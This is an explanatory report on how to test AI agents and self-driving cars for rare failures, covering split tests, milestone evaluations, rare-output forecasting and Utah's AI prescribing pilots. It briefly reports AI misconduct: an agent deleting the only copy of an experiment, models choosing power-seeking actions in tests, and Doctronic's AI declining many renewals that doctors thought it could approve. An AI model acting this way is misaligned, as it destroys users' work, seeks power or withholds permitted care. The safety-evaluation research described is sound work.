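Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, of the time. A tester who wants to show 99% for the whole task might try to show 99.9% for each step. At 95% confidence, each step would have to pass 2,995 times in a row, which takes 29,950 step runs in total. Passing the whole task 299 times in a row shows 99% at the same confidence and takes 2,990 step runs.

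The separate tests cost ten times as much because the tester ignores how their results combine. If step 1 fails with probability p₁, step 2 with probability p₂ and so on, the chance of passing every step n times is

(1 − p₁)ⁿ × (1 − p₂)ⁿ × … × (1 − p₁₀)ⁿ = Rⁿ

where R is the chance that the whole task succeeds. Rⁿ is also the chance of passing the whole task n times in a row. So if the tester pools the results, 299 passes of each step are enough to show 99%, and the 2,995 passes would have shown 99.9%. Pooling removes the tenfold penalty, but the tester still has to run 2,990 steps, the same as in the test of the whole task.

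Each step also needs the same amount of testing. If nine steps each pass 299 out of 299 tests and the tenth passes 100 out of 100, the whole task could still fail 3% of the time, because the tenth step alone could fail that often.

If the steps don't fail independently, the calculation usually underestimates how often the whole task succeeds. In the extreme case, where all ten steps fail in the same runs, the task succeeds 99.9% of the time, not 99.0%.

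### Where splitting a test saves time

Splitting a test can still save a lot of time in other ways. In the earlier test of 299 eight-hour tasks, for example, the agent takes two hours per task, so each task could be split into eight 15-minute parts.

If the tester has a saved starting point for each part, all the parts can run at once. The wait falls from two hours to 15 minutes, although running the model costs the same. Longer tasks save more time. A 100-hour task split into ten equal parts could finish in ten hours.

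Testing in parts also saves running time when an update affects only one part, as when the agent gets a new tool that it uses at one point in the task. Retesting that part 299 times takes 75 hours, compared with 598 hours for the whole test. A new model changes every part, so the tester has to repeat the whole test.

Testers can also start at the hard part. Suppose only the last part fails, once in 100 runs, and they want to study ten failures. They would need about 1,000 full runs, which would take 2,000 hours. Starting each run from a saved copy of the work just before the last part would reduce that to 250 hours.

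Saved starting points can be expensive, however. If the agent has to produce them, the tester still has to run all the earlier parts of the task. Reusing a few starting points many times also gives less evidence than running the same number of tests from different ones. A company that already keeps records of half-finished work can get starting points from them at little expense.

### When two parts have to fail together

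Engineers often add redundancy, a second system that can do the job if the first fails. Suppose a car has two separate systems, or channels, for detecting obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. Showing this directly would take 300 million obstacles without a joint miss. Testing one channel to one miss in 10,000 takes 29,956 obstacles, so the tester seems to need only about 60,000 for both.

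This enormous saving is possible only if there are almost no common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. For example, low sun might blind two cameras, or an error in a shared map might make two programs fail.

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million |
| 0.1% | Once in 9 million |
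| 1% | Once in a million |
| 10% | Once in 100,000 |

If 1% of failures share a cause, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as the simple calculation predicts. A third channel won't help much if the same cause disables all three.

Testing the channels separately is little shorter if testers must also measure how often both fail together. To show that the second channel fails in fewer than 1% of the cases where the first one fails, a tester needs 299 failures of the first channel in which the second one worked. If the first channel fails on one obstacle in 10,000, collecting them takes about three million obstacles. Testing the pair directly to one joint failure in a million takes the same number. The shorter test is possible only if engineers have another reason to believe that the channels' failures rarely share a cause.

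### Testing a car's sensors separately

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, want a self-driving car to make a dangerous sensing mistake less than once in a billion hours. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they propose three separate sensing systems, based on different technologies, that decide by majority vote. A mistake can be a miss, in which the car overlooks a danger, or a ghost, in which it sees a danger that isn't there and may brake hard for no reason. The car makes a dangerous mistake only if at least two systems make the same type of mistake at once.

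Let p be the highest chance per hour that any one system makes a given type of mistake. Let c be how many times more often two systems make it together than they would if they were independent. There are three pairs of systems and two types of mistake, so

chance of a dangerous mistake ≤ 6cp²

With c equal to 1, each system is allowed to make each type of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. A zero-failure test of that rate takes about 232,000 hours, compared with three billion for the car's sensing as a whole. Engineers can test all three systems, and new versions of them, on the same recorded drives because a sensing system has little effect on what other drivers do. The car's planning software affects other drivers, so the paper relies on formal driving rules for that part instead of more test miles.

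Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors that c is low. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake metal objects for obstacles, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure c.

A shared condition can raise c even if it never makes failure certain. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time, and it makes each of two systems a hundred times as likely to miss something. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, both systems will miss the same thing about 25 times as often as you would expect from their average rates. To compensate, each system would need to be five times more reliable, and the test would take about 1.2 million hours, still far less than three billion.

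A true common cause increases the risk more. If 1% of each system's mistakes coincide with the same mistake in another system, the formula allows a dangerous mistake once in 1.3 million hours, almost 800 times the target rate. Making each system ten times more reliable would then make the car only ten times safer instead of a hundred. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which builds on the same driving rules, concludes that engineers can't judge one sensor in isolation and must consider how independent the systems are.

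### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Different sensors at least have different physical weaknesses. Separate programs may have less protection, as Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together, and ran every version on a million random inputs.

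Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. This was far more overlap than there would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so people who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same ones.

The experiment shows that writing programs separately is weak evidence that they will fail independently. A second program could still be useful, since many failures affected only one version. AI models may be even less independent than the students' programs, because companies train them on much of the same text.

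### Milestones and expert help

Testing for a rare event takes less time when the event requires several likelier events to happen together, because each can be tested separately and the results multiplied. One example is two channels failing together. Another is a weak agent succeeding at a long, difficult task, which safety researchers want to measure when the task is dangerous and success is the event they need to rule out.

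Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed two methods for testing a long task in parts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. For each stage, the tester starts the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The tester then multiplies the stages' success rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

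Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 20% of the time. It completes the whole task 0.16% of the time, or once in 625 attempts. Running each milestone 100 times would estimate that rate with a typical error of about 41% of its value, and would take only as long as 100 full runs. Reaching the same precision with full runs alone would require about 3,700 of them. Testing the milestones separately saves nothing for an agent that nearly always succeeds, because failing any one milestone fails the task.

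Some tasks are too hard for the agent even in stages, so Phuong and colleagues had an expert help with these. At each step, the model suggests several possible actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and the expert takes the first one that would make progress. If that action is ranked i, they multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first suggestion and 1/12 for the third.

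*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with full runs on ten tasks that the agents could sometimes complete. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times.

The milestone method worked well when the researchers counted a full run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method underestimated success. The agents had found routes that skipped milestones or took them in a different order. The researchers had chosen highly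 sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, so they expect larger errors on work such as debugging a large program.

Expert help did worse, with estimates that were too low for every task and only weakly related to the real success rates. The formula explains much of this. If the model's first suggestion is good enough at all ten steps of a task, the method estimates a success rate of one in 1,024, even for an agent that would succeed every time on its own.

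Underestimating an agent's ability does little harm to a company that wants to use it for ordinary work, because the agent turns out better than expected. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same error makes the agent look safer than it is.

### What ten failures at each milestone prove

A correct milestone result can still support very different conclusions about an agent that retries after failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. The paper's method gives 97.5% confidence that this agent would complete the whole task in one uninterrupted pass less than once in about 16,600 tries.

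Suppose the agent can keep trying, and each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the test results guarantee that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the same results guarantee this for only 10 attempts. An intruder who loses access after each mistake is like the agent that starts over, while one who can save stolen passwords and return the next day is like the agent that keeps its progress.

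Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that the milestone runs don't test the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points. This must hold whatever the agent has learned or remembered by then, not just on average. Suppose an agent finds a useful tool in one campaign out of ten, and passes all four milestones with the tool but none without it. Separate tests from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying these rates suggests one complete success in 10,000 campaigns, when the true rate is one in ten.

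Benchmarks also use milestones to give partial credit, and the resulting score is easy to mistake for a chance of success. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests agents that gather information from the web and turn it into finished documents. It scores checkpoints because counting only complete successes is too coarse a measure for such hard tasks. An agent that passes four of five checkpoints on every task scores 80% without finishing a single task. An agent that finishes 80% of tasks and passes no checkpoints on the rest gets the same score.

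### A million steps without an error

A system called MAKER has completed a very long task by dividing it into the smallest possible steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

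MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and called it separately for each vote on a move. On short answers, the model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so it would have practically no chance of completing a million moves with one attempt at each. MAKER therefore collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. If errors are independent, this reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which gives about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

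Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers gave the model the strategy in advance, so it did not have to plan. Given that strategy, each call needed only the current positions of the disks and the previous move. Every move had one correct answer, so MAKER could count identical answers as votes. Each call also started without the reasoning and mistakes from earlier calls, which can lead a model to make more errors later in a long run.

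The same features made the task easy to test in parts. Meyerson and colleagues knew the right position before every move, so they could test moves in any order. They tried 10,000 random moves twice, and no move came out wrong both times, which suggested that the errors were independent.

In the full puzzle, the errors weren't entirely independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain, especially when the researchers kept very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The sample of 10,000 moves, about 1% of the total, had a 99% chance of missing that move. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer there than the right one, voting would probably have selected the wrong answer and ruined the whole run.

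METR's definition of a long task excludes such puzzles. A long task must be coherent work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. Searching an enormous text for a few facts doesn't qualify, because many people could each search a page. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The moves of the Hanoi puzzle follow from one another, but because the strategy and every position are known in advance, the puzzle is close to a million very short tasks. Under METR's definition, the tasks that would benefit most from testing in parts are the hardest to split.

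Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether all important problems can be divided this way. They had early success with agents that split up large multiplications themselves, but multiplication also has clear parts and a single right answer.

### Mistakes that surface later

In ordinary agent work, a run can fail even though each step looks right. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, many of which were released as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They judged each step by what the agent could have known at the time.

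Testing each step is not enough to tell whether a run solved its task. In 588 runs, the agent failed although the annotators found no single decisive mistake. In another 343, it made a mistake and still solved the task. A tester who passed a run only if every step looked right would have been wrong about these 931 runs, or 37% of the total. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the tester would have been less wrong about the overall success rate, putting it at about 55% when it was 46%.

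Agents often went wrong long before their runs ended. In the benchmark's failed computer-use runs, the first mistake typically came around the seventh step, while the typical run lasted 24 steps. In about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A test that starts at the last part, with all the earlier work done correctly, would never reproduce a failure caused by an early mistake.

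The error rate also depended strongly on the step before.

| Chance that a step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

A tester who starts every step from a correct state would get results close to those in the middle column and miss those in the last. Part of the difference between the two columns probably comes from hard tasks, on which agents make many mistakes in a row whether or not one causes the next. Either way, the tester needs some starting points that contain the agent's own mistakes.

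Whether a mistake ruins the task depends on the agent's environment. Software agents solved 72% of the tasks on which they had made a mistake, because failing tests and error messages helped them correct it. Computer-use agents solved only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery as directional, because the samples were smaller. Most of the runs also used models from 2025, so newer agents may recover more often.

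Some of the worst actions looked harmless when each step was judged alone. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Of the 65 unsafe actions identified in the study, 54% were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct, so checking each step for task errors would have missed them.

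Grading the parts is difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in each failed run. Even the best model found the exact step in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs. A small model that the researchers trained for the task did better, but a tester who uses a general-purpose model to grade every step will probably get many wrong grades.

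### Safe alone, less safe in a team

Testing one agent may not show how a team of the same agents will behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model.

In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the exercise if the program missed it. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other job, they built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

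The next table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was. For the first job, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles free of misinformation. Each result comes from about 30 runs.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
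| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. Neither a model's behaviour when working alone nor its result in one team would have predicted its behaviour in the other team.

On the sepsis job, the main reason seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Each programmer worked on one module and was less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data. Those that noticed the program was missing patients were also less likely to fix the problem. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender, they accounted for only 16%, which could be chance, so something else must explain most of that gap.

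Checking the parts didn't reliably help. The researchers had agents review each module before accepting it, and in some teams told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither kind of review made the teams as safe as a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any module, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. With both measures, Mythos Preview's teams caught about 25 percentage points more sepsis cases than a single agent did.

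Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and only on jobs with a built-in conflict between safety and cost, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. The sepsis result is still a clear example of how a program can fail when all its parts pass, since eight modules can each do what the manager asked while the finished program sends sick patients home.

### When is it sound to test in parts?

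An agent that pays invoices might read an invoice, match it with an order and enter the payment. Each step passes on a short record with everything the next one needs, and the tester knows what the record should contain. The payment is correct only if all three steps succeed. If the tester tries each step on records from real work, in their usual mix of easy and hard cases, multiplying the three success rates should give roughly the success rate of the whole task.

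Debugging a large program meets few of these conditions. The next step depends on everything the agent has already tried, there are many routes to a working program, and a change that looks right may later cause a failure in another part. A tester can still find faults by testing steps separately, but has no sound way to combine their success rates into a success rate for the whole job.

Suppose a second agent checks the payments. If the first agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and the checker misses one in 100 of those mistakes, the company can expect one wrong payment in 10,000. But the checker's miss rate has to be measured on the first agent's own mistakes, because mistakes that a tester invents may be much easier to spot.

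Some full runs can reveal whether the parts work together. Suppose the separate tests predict 99% success for the whole task. If that is right, 30 full runs have only about a 0.3% chance of producing three or more failures, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the separate tests missed something. But if the connections between the parts cause one extra failure in 100 runs, there is a 74% chance that no such failure will occur in 30 runs. Ruling out such a problem at 95% confidence takes 299 full runs, so a tester with no other evidence that the parts work together still needs the full test.

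## What evidence besides counted failures can shorten a test?

When failures are too rare to wait for, a tester can count something more common, such as near misses, or rely partly on evidence gathered before the test. A developer can also release the system to a few users and continue the test while they use it.

### From near misses to crashes

A near miss is a dangerous event short of a failure, such as two cars coming within a second of colliding. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a tester can measure their rate with much less driving. Engineers used to convert that rate into a crash rate by assuming a fixed ratio between the two. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, lets them estimate the ratio from how close the near misses came to being crashes.

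The usual measure of closeness is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. In the method that *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses, the tester keeps only encounters below some threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and fits a curve to how quickly closer encounters become rarer. A crash is an encounter in which the time reaches zero, so

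P(crash | near miss) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly closer encounters become rarer, and ξ sets whether that decline slows or speeds up near zero. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u/σ).

Suppose a car has 1,000 near misses in 100,000 miles and σ is 0.217 seconds. If ξ is zero, encounters become ten times rarer with each half-second closer to a collision. The table shows how much a small change in ξ matters.

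| ξ | Below 1.5 seconds | Below 1 second | Below 0.5 seconds | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 126 | 23 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1,000 | 73 | 2 | 0.008 |

The highest and lowest crash estimates differ by a factor of about 650. The tester could probably tell the three curves apart with 1,000 near misses. With only 100, the curves would predict about two, one and zero encounters below half a second, so the tester would mostly be guessing which curve was right. If ξ were −0.15, the formula would give a crash probability of zero.

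In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the theory to right-angle crashes at urban junctions. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), they used no accident records, only the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues more recently used sensor data from self-driving cars to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

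*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression. That doesn't show that the methods' predictions are close to the real crash rates. Checking a predicted rate to within 20% takes about 96 real crashes, which a group of busy junctions may have had but a new self-driving car has not.

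The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which can be false for a self-driving car. Suppose a car brakes early for every pedestrian it detects and doesn't brake at all for the few it misses. It will have hardly any near misses with the pedestrians it detects, so the curve will predict almost no crashes, no matter how often the car fails to detect someone.

Companies sometimes count disengagements, when a person takes over driving, as near misses. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a falling trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but not for claiming that a car is safe.

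For an AI agent, a near miss might be a dangerous command that a filter blocks, or a wrong payment that a checker catches. If a filter lets through one dangerous command in 1,000, a company that sees it block 1,000 should expect about one accident. But the agent may also issue a kind of dangerous command that the filter never recognizes, and those commands cause accidents without adding to the count of near misses.

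### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Unlike blocked commands, a language model's responses have a natural scale, comparable to seconds to collision. A developer can often calculate how likely a model was to give a harmful response even when it gave a harmless one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. They tested a few hundred queries and used extreme value theory to predict the highest elicitation probabilities among many thousands.

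Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. On their curve,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

The tester fits C and β to the ten riskiest queries in the small test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this curve it shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold. At 100,000 queries it is about 1.8, so the tester should expect one query with about a one-in-60 chance of producing the harmful response.

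Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the results for up to 500,000. They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The table converts their average errors into factors and compares them with those of a simpler method that fits one curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

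| Forecast | Extreme value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 320 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

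A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 or 50 is far too inaccurate for an insurer setting a price, but it may still be useful to a developer who only wants to know whether a problem is likely to appear after release. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the extreme value method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

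Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability much more accurately when they looked for any useful instructions instead of one exact sentence, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. But they could no longer calculate each elicitation probability directly and had to sample at least 100 responses per query. A test of 1,000 queries then needs at least 100,000 responses, enough to try 100,000 different queries once each. The method therefore saves responses only if the tester forecasts beyond 100,000 queries or stops sampling the harmless queries early. Repeating each task 100 times would cost far more for an agent, because its runs last much longer than a chat response.

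The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the queries differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models handle billions of queries a day.

Some failures are too rare even for this method. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the chance that, for an input drawn from a defined set, a model's most likely next token is a particular one. If that chance is far below one in n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain none that produce the token, so the tester can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

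*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method sets a series of levels, each closer to the harmful output, and multiplies the chances of getting from one level to the next. If one in ten inputs passes at each of nine levels, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. Testing 1,000 independent inputs at each level, or 9,000 in total, would give a typical error of about 28%, while plain sampling would need about 12 billion inputs for the same precision. As with milestones for agents, the estimate is accurate only if the inputs tested at each level are representative of those that would actually reach it.

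Both studies deal with single tokens, and whole conversations are harder. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, such as profanity or a sudden switch of language. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which collects real examples by sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. This baseline still depends on waiting for failures, because collecting 100 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses takes about 100 million responses.

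### How much is a prior belief worth?

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system should need less testing to be convinced. Bayesian statistics can account for this, but the assessor normally has to state before the test how likely every possible failure rate is. Few people can justify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the details they invent can determine the conclusion.

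Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to specify much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that these cars cause at least 100 times fewer deaths than human drivers." Many different sets of beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the test.

If there are no deaths in the test, the least favourable case is simple. Either the cars only just meet the 100-fold goal, or they are very slightly worse than human drivers, which makes them as hard as possible to expose. The number of miles for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is then

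n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where θ is the assessor's confidence in the goal before the test, p is the human death rate and ε is the goal. The 19 comes from 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% sure starts with odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them.

For the death rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the formula gives these distances. The report's zero-failure test requires 275 million miles.

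| Confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A strong belief that the cars meet the safety goal cuts the required distance by three quarters. A belief of 50% barely reduces it, and at 10% the assessor needs more driving than the standard test requires. If the assessor is 90% sure of a weaker goal, that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers, the distance rises from 69 million miles to 137 million. No amount of driving without a death can make the assessor confident that the death rate is below the goal.

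A single death can undo the saving. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the standard test that allows one death takes about 435 million. After a death, the least favourable belief is that good cars are almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues consider possible. The death is therefore strong evidence that the cars are not good. After 43 deaths, the same assessor would need 79 billion miles to show a rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 6.4 billion for an assessor who began by treating every rate as equally likely.

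With this method, an assessor can also use evidence from one city in another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the cars, they need no further testing there. If the assessor is 99% sure, the cars must drive another 19 million miles without a death, and if the assessor is 80% sure, they must drive 170 million. This is more than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the cars meet the 100-fold goal in the second city.

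All of this depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and contains no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could then ask what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to have no safety faults. Some conventional systems have such a record, but self-driving cars barely do. A developer of AI agents might get similar support from a hard limit, such as a payment system that can't send more than $100. The developer could then be confident that the agent won't make a larger payment, but not that it will pay the right person.

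### Utah's prescribing pilot

Waymo collected most of its evidence on injuries while it was carrying passengers. A staged release deliberately collects evidence during use, starting with few users and close supervision, then adding users and reducing supervision if the results are good.

Utah is using this approach for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of the one-year pilot, which the company Nolla Health runs. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

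If the first 100 cases contain no failures, the state can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A first stage with no failures would only just rule out a 3% rate. At that rate, the 500 patients in the second stage would receive 15 bad prescriptions on average, each before a doctor saw the prescription.

These limits apply only to failures that the reviewers recognize. If they notice only half of the bad prescriptions, the limit after 500 cases without a known failure is about 1.2%. A doctor who reviews a prescription the same day can't see a skin reaction that starts two weeks later, so the state also needs reports from patients.

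The state formally requires a pilot like Nolla's to reach at least 95% agreement with doctors before it moves on from the first stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that makes the AI block or hand over a case if, for example, the patient is pregnant or under 18. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in earlier real cases. At 96%, doctors would disagree with the AI about 20 times in 500 cases, so the 0.6% limit can apply only to a narrower kind of failure, such as a harmful prescription.

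Doctors also disagree with each other. Utah has an older pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second usually approved the renewal, and 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one of the two. The doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

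Doctronic's disagreements are also near misses of a sort, because a doctor corrects the decision before it can do harm. The company grades each one by medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that it knew of no serious safety incidents.

The state originally let Doctronic's pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but has since changed the rule to require 250 for each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 cases without a failure would have left an upper limit of 11% on each group's failure rate. With 250 cases per group and no failures, the limit is 1.2%.

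### What must monitoring catch?

In the last stage, most prescriptions get no review, so a new fault can affect many patients before anyone notices. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, doctors check 10% of cases, and an update makes one prescription in 100 wrong. With weekly checks, ten patients get a wrong prescription before the first check, which has a 63% chance of including at least one of those prescriptions. With monthly checks, about 40 patients get a wrong prescription before the first check, although the larger sample has a 98% chance of revealing the fault.

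Nolla's weekly samples would be more frequent than the monthly audits of at least 10% of cases required under the state's general description of such pilots. A company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and its system then goes back to having doctors review every prescription.

Even a helpful change to an AI system can make its past record weaker evidence. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those cases. A founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but the additional approvals would be cases the AI used to pass to a doctor, so its earlier approvals would be weak evidence about them.

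### Who bears the risk in the meantime?

During the first stage of the Nolla pilot, patients are about as safe as in ordinary care, and the company pays for the doctors' time that the additional safety requires. From the second stage on, patients bear the medical risk, but the law leaves much of the financial risk with the company. Nolla's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and other parties (2026) bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm, and requires it to carry insurance for such harm or cover the cost itself. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but patients get compensation only after they are harmed.

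In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. It also said it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live.

The state refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't show whether the later phases are safe. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

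Doctronic argues that delay also causes deaths. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and risks a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Together, these figures imply that this difficulty causes about 37,500 deaths a year.

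Faster refills could prevent only some of those deaths, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine. The state says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. The argument is much weaker for acne, where delay is rarely life-threatening.

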